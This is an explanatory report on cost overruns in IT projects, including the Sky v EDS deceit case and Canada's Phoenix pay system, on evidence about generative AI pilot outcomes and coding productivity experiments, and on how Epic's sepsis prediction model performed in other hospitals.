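A British judge found the IT contractor EDS liable for deceit in a case brought by the broadcaster BSkyB, usually called Sky. Sky had hired EDS in 2000, under a £48 million contract, to build a customer-service system for its call centres in Scotland. The relationship broke down in 2002 and Sky finished the work itself, at a cost of £265 million, according to Out-Law (2010), a legal news service. The system went into use in March 2006, according to *Sky successful in deceit claim against EDS* (2010) from Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented Sky.

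In January 2010 Mr Justice Ramsey ruled that EDS had deceived Sky about how long the work would take. EDS had told Sky that it had properly analysed the time needed and had reasonable grounds for believing it could meet the dates. But the manager who led the bid had offered dates he thought Sky wanted, knowing he had no proper basis for them. The deceit was the claim to have evidence for the forecast, so an honest, careful forecast that turned out wrong would not have been fraud.

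Sky's four other fraud claims, about EDS's resources, cost estimate, "proven technology" and methods, failed. Out-Law describes the fraudulent promise as delivery "on time and budget", but the law firm CMS says the judge did not hold EDS liable for misrepresenting the cost. The judge did find that EDS had made some negligent misrepresentations and breached the contract.

The contract limited EDS's liability to £30 million, but the limit did not apply to fraud. EDS, which Hewlett-Packard had bought in 2008, settled for £318 million, more than six times the original price. To work out Sky's loss, the court considered what would have happened without the deceit and concluded that Sky would have hired PwC instead. This comparison makes sense for any buyer, because the realistic alternative to a disappointing system is usually another imperfect one.

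Sky's final cost was about five and a half times the contract price, but this ratio reflects more than EDS's optimism. EDS blamed the project's unspecified scope, and the system Sky finished may have differed from the one EDS priced.

### What usually happens to the budget

Lawsuits over software are a poor guide to ordinary projects because satisfied customers have no reason to sue. Surveys have problems too. The best-known one, the Standish Group's *Chaos Report*, made IT projects look very risky. *Double Whammy* (2013), a paper on IT project risk, recounts academics' complaints that the report's sample was skewed towards failures and that its methods were opaque. A survey of 412 project managers gave a much milder picture, with overruns of about 7%, but it relied on managers' accounts of their own projects.

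Comparing written budgets with recorded costs avoids some of these problems. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues gathered records of 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US government agencies, through freedom-of-information requests, and the rest from companies. For 4,677 projects, they had both the estimate in the final business case and the actual cost. They divided the actual cost by the estimate, so a ratio of 1.0 means a project was exactly on budget.

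The median ratio of actual to expected cost was 1.0, so about half the projects cost no more than expected. The mean was 1.8, an average overrun of 80%. The largest overrun was on a small piece of workflow software that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Overspend?*, had found a similar pattern in 1,355 public-sector IT projects, which were much larger, averaging about $130 million. The typical project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned. However, 18% of the projects exceeded their budgets by more than a quarter, and their typical overrun was 130%. The two studies share authors and both draw on US government records, so they do not independently confirm each other.

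A project can also stay within budget because it has been scaled back. Budzier and Flyvbjerg report that half of public-sector IT projects had their budgets cut over the previous four years, by an average of 75%. A project that delivers a fraction of what its sponsors wanted for a fraction of the money counts as an underspend. The reassuring median may therefore obscure many projects that disappointed their sponsors.

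### What a fat tail does to an average

The gap between the median and the mean comes from a small number of very large overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that these follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common than under the familiar bell curve. If x is the ratio of actual to estimated cost, the formula for its probability density is

f(x) = ((α − 1) ÷ x₀) × (x ÷ x₀)^(−α), for x > x₀

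Here x₀ is the point where the pattern begins, and α controls how quickly larger overruns become rarer. A smaller α means a fatter tail. The best fit was x₀ = 2.0 and α = 2.3, so the formula describes projects that cost more than twice their estimates. The data included 495 such projects, about 11% of the total. A lognormal distribution, a common alternative, fitted the data less well.

Under the formula, a project that costs more than double its estimate has a (x ÷ 2)^(−1.3) chance of exceeding some higher ratio x. About 41% of these projects cost more than four times the estimate, and about 41% of those cost more than eight times. Because the chance of a further doubling stays the same, a manager who has watched a budget double can't reasonably assume that the worst is over. With a bell curve, that assumption would be reasonable, since each further doubling would be far less likely than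 the one before.

The average of a power-law tail is x₀ × (α − 1) ÷ (α − 2), which here is 2.0 × 1.3 ÷ 0.3, or about 8.7. The 11% of projects in the tail therefore contribute about 0.9 to the overall mean of 1.8, as much as all the other projects together. The tail average is also very sensitive to α because the denominator is small. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, α averaged 2.35, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The average cost in the tail is 5.6 times the estimate if α is 2.55 and about 15 times if α is 2.15, so even thousands of projects are too few to determine the average precisely.

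More data would make the average more accurate, but only slowly. Usually, a sample four times as large halves the typical error in an average. When α is 2.3, the variance is infinite and the same increase reduces the error by only about a quarter. Published averages have changed a lot. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, reported a mean overrun of 27% in 1,471 projects, about a third of the later figure. Differences in the kinds of project studied may explain part of that change. In the 2011 study, one in six projects overran by 200% on average, which implies that the rest averaged about 8% under budget.

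Adding the average overrun to a quotation would set aside too much for most IT projects and far too little for a disastrous one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and write that the average overrun "does not exist", because beyond about seven times the estimate the fitted α falls below 2 and the mathematical mean becomes infinite. But their main fit has a finite mean, and in practice a sponsor eventually stops paying. Average delays are more dependable, since the tail for schedules was thinner, with an α of 3.3 in the 962 projects that had the data.

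### Why a few projects go so far over

The proposed explanation is that the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a problem in one part forces changes in others. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare this to a forest fire, where the damage from a lightning strike depends on how many trees stand close together.

They tested the idea in a simulation of a system with 300 components, each with a planned cost of one unit. About half had no connections. Most of the rest were linked to between one and five others, but one component was linked to 25 and another to 75. In each of 5,000 runs, a randomly chosen component went over budget by between 0.1 and 280 units. The same overrun then spread to every component linked to it, and from those to the components linked to them. Total costs across the runs had a tail that resembled a power law, with an α of 2.5.

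The simulation shows that interdependence could produce such a tail, but it is weak evidence that this happens in real projects. The simulation started with two extremely well-connected components, and its largest initial overrun came from the most extreme project in the real data. The power-law pattern appeared only above about 29 times the planned cost, whereas in real projects it began at twice the estimate. The researchers had no records of how overruns spread between components in real projects.

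### IT beside other kinds of project

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compared IT with 22 other types of project and concluded that its cost risk was uniquely high. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) gives figures for all 23 types, which make clearer what is unusual about IT.

| Type of project | Mean ratio of actual to estimated cost | Share more than 50% over budget |
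|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1.01 | 2% |
| Roads | 1.15 | 10% |
| IT | 1.73 | 18% |
| Dams (other than hydroelectric) | 1.71 | 33% |
| Nuclear power | 2.20 | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 2.57 | 76% |

Fourteen of the other project types have a larger share of projects that run more than 50% over budget than IT does, but only four have a higher mean overrun. IT and non-hydroelectric dams have almost the same mean, although large overruns are nearly twice as common among the dams. Large overruns are therefore less common in IT than in dam building, but bigger when they happen. An organisation can complete several IT projects without trouble and conclude that it is good at them, when it just hasn't had a bad one yet.

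Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute solar power's good record to modularity, since a solar farm consists of identical units that barely depend on each other. They classed solar, wind, electricity transmission and pipelines as modular and found a mean ratio of 1.12 for these, against 1.54 for everything else. But these four types also had the lowest overruns, and the researchers had no independent measure of modularity to choose them by, so the comparison is partly circular.

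Standard software was the riskiest category in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's public-sector data, although the theory might seem to favour it over bespoke software, which is written for one customer. About a quarter of the standard software projects had large overruns, compared with 18% of the bespoke ones. Budzier and Flyvbjerg do not establish why. One possibility is that buyers expect a finished product and then pay to alter it, which is how Waste Management described its own experience.

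### Phoenix, a failure that the tests predicted

Canada's Phoenix pay system also began as standard software. Its history is unusually well documented because the Auditor General of Canada examined the project's records and executives' emails for *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018).

In 2009 the Canadian government decided to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees. The Treasury Board approved C$155 million for new software, and the department in charge, Public Services and Procurement Canada, hired IBM in 2011 to adapt PeopleSoft, a commercial product. The wider programme also moved many pay staff to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and the government expected it to save about C$70 million a year.

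In 2012 IBM told the department that the software would cost C$274 million, which was more than the department had budgeted. The executives running the project worked with IBM to shrink the system to fit the budget rather than ask for more money. They removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay. They also assigned fewer people, left some functions untested, and shortened the gap between the two stages of the launch from seven months to two.

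The department had planned to pilot Phoenix in one department, whose pay the old system would continue to process. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects, and because rescheduling would have delayed the launch. The instability and defects were also good reasons to postpone the launch, but the executives kept the date.

The auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions that payroll staff needed at launch and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed their tests, and the department had not retested them. It had not tested Phoenix as a whole either.

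The savings forecast was also becoming harder to meet. Each pay adviser had previously handled about 184 employees' files, and the department predicted that this would rise to 200 after the move to Miramichi and to at least 400 with Phoenix. By July 2015 it knew that advisers at the new centre were managing only about 150. To reach 400, Phoenix would now have to make them 2.7 times as productive, rather than twice as productive as the department had predicted. The executives did not change the forecast or the number of staff.

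Just before a briefing in January 2016, 14 departments and agencies told the department that they had significant concerns. On 11 February the consultancy Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay arrangements, and running the old system in parallel. Another outside review concluded that Phoenix was ready, but everyone on its interview list worked on the project, and the project's executives had approved the list. On 18 February the executives told the department's most senior official that everything was ready. Phoenix went live six days later in 34 departments and agencies, and in the remaining 67 in April.

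In early April 2016, 30% of employees paid through Phoenix had errors in their pay, and a year later 51% did. By June 2017 the government had more than C$520 million in overpayments and underpayments to correct, and nearly 500,000 pay requests were waiting. The auditors judged the system less efficient and more expensive than the one it replaced. Staffing also contributed to the problems, as requests had begun piling up before the launch because many experienced advisers had not moved to Miramichi.

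Unlike a misleading demonstration, the failed tests and Gartner's warning before the launch were a fairly accurate forecast of what followed, and the measured workload showed that the savings were unlikely. But the senior official heard about the project only from the executives who wanted to launch it. A better test would have made little difference unless someone independent had reported the result to the official.

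Phoenix also shows a weakness in the statistics on overruns. Because the executives had cut the system to fit its budget, a study that compared budget and cost at launch might record it as a success. Much of the expense came after launch, as departments tried to correct people's pay. That expense may become harder to count. In *Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix*, the Public Service Alliance of Canada, a union, objects to a Treasury Board recommendation to stop reporting the system's costs publicly.

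### How far this applies to AI

How relevant these records are to an AI product depends mainly on how many other systems the buyer has to connect it to. Overruns on projects from 2002 to 2014 reveal very little about buying a chat assistant, because a company can subscribe with little installation work and abandon a pilot after a few weeks. An agent that reads customer records, changes invoices and starts payments is closer to Phoenix, because it has to work with many interdependent systems. For such a project, old IT projects are a reasonable reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases used to make a forecast. AI may have made the programming cheaper, but data that end in 2014 can't show whether it has also made extreme overruns rarer.

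The samples are not random. Only 29 of the 367 companies that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached agreed to take part, and the researchers suspect that companies willing to share records manage their projects better than most. The researchers also left out terminated projects because reliable final figures were not available. Both limitations probably make the results look too good. Leaving out terminated projects could matter more for AI, because a product that is quick to install is also easier to give up.

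The costs may not be comparable either, because the 2022 figures exclude maintenance and operation. For an AI system, these can include a charge for every use and the wages of people who check its output, so a project could finish on budget and still cost far more each month than its buyer expected. The estimates in these data come from final business cases rather than directly from vendors, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe those cases as the outcome of negotiation within the organisation. An overrun can therefore reflect a seller's false promise, as it partly did at Sky, or a buyer's refusal to accept a realistic price.

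These figures do not measure benefit, which is their most serious limitation. A system can be useless even if it arrives on time and on budget, or repay its cost many times over despite being late and expensive. The records therefore cannot show how often demonstrations misled buyers about the software's usefulness. In the Sky case, experts did estimate how far the finished system had reduced phone calls and the loss of customers, but they did so because the court needed a figure for damages. Buyers who want such an estimate for their own use have to start measuring while the old system is still running.

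## Do generative AI pilots deliver the savings that were claimed?

Generative AI systems, which produce text, code or images from written instructions, usually cost far less to try than a payroll system, and many companies have run pilots. The best-known estimates of how many pilots failed, published by consultancies and research groups, range from 42% to 95%. But they count different things, and none compares what a seller promised with what the buyer saved. Experiments on computer programming come closer to this comparison, because researchers timed the work and, in one case, collected forecasts first.

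### What the failure rates count

The lowest figure comes from S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), which surveyed 1,006 managers and IT professionals in North America and Europe in late 2024. Respondents whose organisations were using or testing AI reported that, on average, their organisations abandoned 46% of projects in proof of concept (an early test of whether an idea works) before production. About 42% of companies abandoned most of their projects, up from 17% a year earlier.

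Respondents answered to the best of their knowledge, and a manager may not know which projects other departments have dropped. The question also covered all AI projects, although S&P blames the increase on the rush to deliver generative AI.

The rise from 17% to 42% that S&P found may also make the change look bigger than it was, because it counts only companies that abandoned more than half of their projects. If companies' abandonment rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, those figures correspond to a rise in the average rate from 31% to 46%.

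Companies were deploying more AI at the same time. In S&P's survey a year earlier, 47% of organisations expected to deploy generative AI by the end of 2024, and 60% did.

Gartner, the consultancy that had warned about Phoenix, reports in *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* that at least 50% of generative AI projects are abandoned after proof of concept. It attributes this to poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value. Gartner analysed hundreds of implementations to identify the main causes, but it does not explain how it chose those implementations or arrived at 50%. The page also advertises Gartner's advice on avoiding failure. The figure adds little to S&P's because readers cannot check the method behind it.

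The 95% comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops ways for AI agents to work together. In the first half of 2025 the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Their summary opens with the finding that 95% of organisations are getting zero return. The closest thing to a basis for this is a chart with the following numbers:

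| Share of organisations that | General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT | Tools for a particular task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted them | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

If every percentage is a share of all organisations, as the summary's wording implies, then the 95% includes the 80% that never piloted a task-specific tool. On that reading, a quarter of the organisations that piloted one succeeded, compared with four in five of those that piloted general-purpose tools. The sample is also small. If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, 5% is two or three organisations, and three successes in 52 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 16%.

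The report also uses more than one definition of success. Under the chart, it counts a tool as successful if users or executives say it has had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. The appendix instead requires deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who points out that a tool can miss the first standard and still produce a return. Werbach could not work out where the 95% figure came from, and he called on the project to release its data or retract the report.

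Other numbers in the report are hard to reconcile with the chart. Challapally and colleagues write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and internally built ones about 33%. If every pilot was one or the other, the overall deployment rate would be at least 33%, so either "deployment" is a weaker standard than "success" or the figures conflict. A table in the report also gives almost the same two numbers as shares of all deployments, rather than as the rates at which each kind of tool reached deployment.

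The claim changed further in Fortune, where Estrada (2025) wrote that about 5% of pilots achieved rapid revenue acceleration, which is not part of either definition. Raynovich, an analyst at the research firm Futuriom, adds that NANDA had an interest in the result, since it builds technology for AI agents and the report recommends agents as the remedy. His own evidence, a database of more than 130 company case studies reporting gains, can't establish a failure rate either because, as he acknowledges, he was looking for successes.

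The interviews are more useful than the headline. One chief information officer had seen dozens of demonstrations that year and thought one or two were useful. A corporate lawyer kept using ChatGPT for drafting even though her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool whose vendor said it used the same underlying technology. The tool produced rigid summaries, and she wanted to go back and forth until the draft was right. These anecdotes can't establish a rate, but the lawyer's shows how a product can disappoint even when its model is good.

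### Why a stopped pilot can be a success

Companies run pilots partly to find out which projects to abandon. Suppose a full rollout costs $1 million and has a one-in-four chance of producing $3 million in benefits, and otherwise produces nothing. A company that goes straight to rollout loses $250,000 on average. If a $50,000 pilot would reliably show whether the tool works, the company can run the pilot first and pay for a rollout only when it will gain $2 million. It then gains $450,000 on average, after paying for the pilot. A company that makes this sound decision on many projects like this will abandon about 75% of its pilots.

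arnon.dk's *The MIT Nanda "Gen AI Divide" report is misleading*, a blog post by an employee of the software vendor Paid, makes a similar point. If every pilot that stops short of production is a failure, then so is a programmer's two-week test of a database that turns out to be unsuitable.

The argument works only if pilots are cheap and informative. A company that spends a year and most of its budget on a pilot gains much less by stopping, and one that stops because of an unrelated budget cut learns nothing about the tool. A project that continues may also have failed. The Phoenix executives cancelled their pilot and launched the system anyway, so Phoenix would not have appeared as a failure in a survey of abandoned projects.

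Still, companies presumably expected most of these projects to work. If they dropped nearly half, the demonstrations and vendor figures that helped persuade them to start poorly predicted which projects they would keep.

### Pilots that reached production

Bain's *Executive Survey* disputes the idea that AI doesn't get past the pilot stage. The consultancy's 197 respondents, surveyed in the third quarter of 2025, reported that 40% of software development pilots had moved to production at scale, as had between a fifth and a third of pilots in fields such as customer service and marketing. This contradicts the idea less than it seems to, because 60% of the software development pilots had not scaled, and some of those will still be running.

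Bain also reports that generative AI met or exceeded expectations in about 80% of cases, but that only 23% of respondents saw more revenue or lower costs from it. The 80% covers only the 59% of companies that Bain counts as meaningful adopters. Of the satisfied respondents, 62% cited better business results or a successful transformation, and 78% of that group could point to a measurable change in revenue or costs. Multiplying the four shares gives the 23% (0.59 × 0.80 × 0.62 × 0.78), so a vendor and a sceptic could accurately quote very different figures from the same survey.

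The consultancy McKinsey ran a larger and more recent survey in May and June 2026, with 1,719 participants in 97 countries. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37% of participants attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT, roughly operating profit) to AI. That share had barely changed in a year, although the share of organisations scaling AI across the enterprise had risen from 38% to 44%. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and described its effect as significant.

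Few organisations can observe what their profit would have been without AI, so these answers are partly guesses. Bain and McKinsey also sell advice on AI. The 37% figure does not establish that AI raised profits at those organisations, or that it failed to at the other 63%. Measuring a tool's effect requires comparing people who used it with similar people who did not, as researchers have done several times with programmers.

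### How a 55.8% time saving shrank

Claims about faster programming rest largely on an experiment with GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, who worked at GitHub, its owner Microsoft and MIT, recruited 95 freelance programmers in 2022. They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and asked everyone to write a simple web server that would pass 12 automatic checks. In each group, 35 people finished. Those assigned to Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

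Random assignment made the comparison fair, but the task suited an AI assistant unusually well. The instructions described the server as a toy that did not need to handle real network requests. Participants started from a prepared skeleton, could see the checks in advance, and earned up to $160 for finishing quickly. Nobody assessed code quality. Peng and colleagues warned that the benefit might differ on other tasks, and that they had not studied developers working together on large projects. Their figure was repeated more widely than this warning. For example, *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) cites the figure to support the claim that generative AI was already having a "dramatic impact" on software development.

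The percentage is also easy to misread because it measures time saved, not extra output. Someone who needs 55.8% less time can do 1 ÷ (1 − 0.558) = 2.26 times as much work in the same period, a productivity gain of 126%. Some later studies measured time and others measured output, so comparing GitHub's result with the output studies requires this conversion.

Companies then ran their own experiments. In a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank, a group using Copilot completed tasks 42% faster than a control group, according to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025). *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at Google that randomly assigned 96 engineers to work with or without three of the company's AI coding features. To make the task more realistic than GitHub's, the researchers had the engineers add a logging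 service to ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code, then build and test it. AI reduced the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

Paradis and colleagues also summarise a study by Cui and others, who pooled three field experiments with 4,867 developers. Those with access to Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for review. That is about 21% less time per request (1 − 1 ÷ 1.26), if the requests stayed the same size. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, finds that every later study of a broader population reported a lower figure than GitHub's.

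A manager who had used the 55.8% figure to forecast time savings for Google's engineers would have overestimated them by about 35 percentage points. AI did save time, and saving a fifth of a programmer's time would normally cover the cost of a subscription. But a manager who had cut a team by half based on the original figure would have had too few programmers left to do the same work.

### Forecasts written down before the result

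Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested the predictions directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They studied 16 experienced developers on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each. The researchers wanted to avoid exercises like GitHub's web server exercise, which probably resembled much of the material the model had learned from.

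For each task, the developer first forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. Those who could mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed) − 1

and adjusted it for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. A negative value means that AI saved time. The developers forecast −24%. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who received a detailed description of the trial and could earn money for accuracy. They forecast −39% and −38%. The result was +19%, the slowdown mentioned earlier, and the developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20%.

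| Who made the estimate | Estimated change in time | Measured change | Error in the estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the experiment by Peng and colleagues, asked afterwards | 26–35% less | 56% less | 21–30 points too low |
| A manager applying GitHub's result to the trial by Paradis and colleagues | 56% less | 21% less | 35 points too high |
| Developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues, asked beforehand | 24% less | 19% more | 43 points too high |
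| The same developers, asked afterwards | 20% less | 19% more | 39 points too high |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less | 19% more | 57 points too high |
| Economists | 39% less | 19% more | 58 points too high |

The top row gives a range because GitHub's participants estimated a 35% gain in productivity, which could mean 35% less time or, strictly, 26% less. Either way, they underestimated the tool. Apart from the manager's borrowed figure, all the estimates lie between 20% and 39% less time, whereas the measured effects range from 56% less to 19% more. People seem to have started from a general idea that AI saves about a third of the time, and adjusted it very little for the specific work.

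For developers in METR's study, the correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged the difference AI would make.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their projects extremely well, while the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The same tools may not slow down someone working on a small new project or in unfamiliar code. In a note on communicating its research, METR (2025) said that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" is a much more robust lesson than that AI slows developers down.

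The size of the slowdown was also uncertain. METR (2026) reports a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. But even if the slowdown was only 2%, the developers overestimated the saving by 26 percentage points and the experts by about 40.

### What newer tools changed

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks for which AI was most useful were dropping out of the experiment.

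Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Measuring how long tasks took was also harder, since a developer might start an AI agent on one task and work on another while it ran.

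METR's inference relies partly on developers knowing where AI helps them most, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. Turning down paid work is better evidence than a survey answer, but some developers in the first trial said AI made the work take less effort, so they may prefer using it even when it is no faster. METR (2026) nevertheless concluded in its February progress report that recent models speed developers up materially, and that this kind of experiment can no longer measure by how much.

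Other methods, with weaker controls, suggest much bigger savings. METR (2026) examined records of seven of its staff members' work with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. The researcher responsible regards this as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people give an agent the tasks it does well. Agents have improved since then, so a buyer should treat all of these numbers as out of date.

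### From hours saved to earnings

AI can speed up work by more than it increases the work's value. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers and researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's explanation is that people take on less valuable tasks when AI makes them quick to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, even though the project barely needs one.

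Even the value estimates may be too high. METR reviewed seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could inspect public results for two and concluded that both were exaggerating. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

Time saved on one activity also gets diluted across a whole job. If an activity takes up a share f of someone's working time and AI makes it s times as fast, the job as a whole becomes

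1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

times as fast. A developer who spends 30% of the week writing code, and now writes it three times as fast, gets through the same week's work 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1) = 1.25 times as fast. If AI wrote the code instantly, the figure would still be only 1.43. To gain more, the developer would have to speed up the meetings, design and review as well, or move to a job with more coding in it.

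The amount of code written is an unreliable measure of productivity. The AI company Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption matters because developers with access to AI in METR's 2025 trial wrote 47% more lines of code per hour the work was forecast to take, but took longer to finish.

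A real increase in output can also leave earnings unchanged. An engineer who saves four hours a week still earns the same salary, and the employer now pays for the AI. Profit rises only if the company sells more, employs fewer people or stops paying someone else. Challapally and colleagues found the clearest savings where companies stopped paying outside suppliers. Some companies they studied saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending contracts for outsourced customer service and document processing, without large cuts to their own staff.

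McKinsey's 2026 survey shows the same gap between individuals and organisations. Among respondents who used AI in their work, 80% said it had improved their productivity, more than twice the share who saw any effect on EBIT. About one in five said operating costs were limiting their organisation's use of AI. In a report described by ITPro, the consultancy Accenture also found that workers' gains were not reaching the wider enterprise. It attributed this to companies introducing AI faster than they changed their processes.

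Executives have overestimated how soon AI would shrink their workforces. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. In 2026, 14% reported that it had. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who responded does not explain it. The share expecting a reduction over the following year has since risen to 39%. If respondents overestimate by the same proportion again, about 17% will report a reduction in 2027.

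## Do vendor figures for clinical prediction models hold up in other hospitals?

Hospitals have often compared vendors' figures for clinical prediction models with their own measurements of the same thing, which none of the surveys of generative AI pilots did. These models use a patient's medical record to estimate the risk of an event such as sepsis or death. Vendors and hospitals usually report the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients who have the event above those who don't, so their results are at least on the same scale. The most studied models come from Epic Systems, an American company whose software stores the records of more than 325 million patients. Epic's first sepsis model did far worse in other hospitals than the company had reported. Its second did about as well as reported, but most of its alerts were still false.

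### The first version at Michigan

Epic built the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in the model's documentation. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

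In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital system, where its AUROC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold they examined, a score of 6, the model flagged 843 of the stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, or 18%, and only 12% of those involved sepsis.

A correct alert is of little use if clinicians have already recognised the illness. The researchers counted the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics before onset or within three hours after it. They found 183, or 7% of all the patients with sepsis, and staff would have had to answer about 38 alerts to find each one. These figures may understate the model's value, since an alert could also have sped up treatment that was given within the three hours, but a hospital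 could not have estimated them from an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

### How clinicians' orders inflated the score

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It also set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh said Epic had in effect developed a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. If clinicians missed a case and nobody billed for it, the patient counted as not having sepsis and a low score counted as correct.

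Epic had also included antibiotics among the model's inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at ten o'clock and orders a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood. The patient starts antibiotics at half past ten, which makes the score jump. At noon, new laboratory results show that the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluator who counts every score before noon will credit the model with a 90-minute advance warning, although the doctor had acted half an hour before the score rose. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

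Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They evaluated the same model three times, each time discarding more of its later scores. The strictest evaluation kept only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a blood lactate test.

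| Scores that counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, a clinician had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The middle row therefore includes many scores that came too late to give clinicians new information. Epic's figure of 0.76 to 0.83 falls between the first two rows, as would be expected if Epic's test had counted some scores from after clinicians acted, although its patients also differed from Michigan's.

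Leakage explains at most part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because a model also has less information early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without data on clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger fall suggests that it relied partly on the orders, but the comparison model's result shows that early prediction was hard for any model with these data.

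An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, but the method may partly explain this result. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score from each stay before the cut-off. A patient without sepsis could have several days to reach a high score, while a patient with sepsis often had only the few hours before the first order.

Results elsewhere were also poor. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model's first version in two county emergency departments. Its sensitivity was 14.7% and its PPV was 7.6%, and the median alert gave no advance warning.

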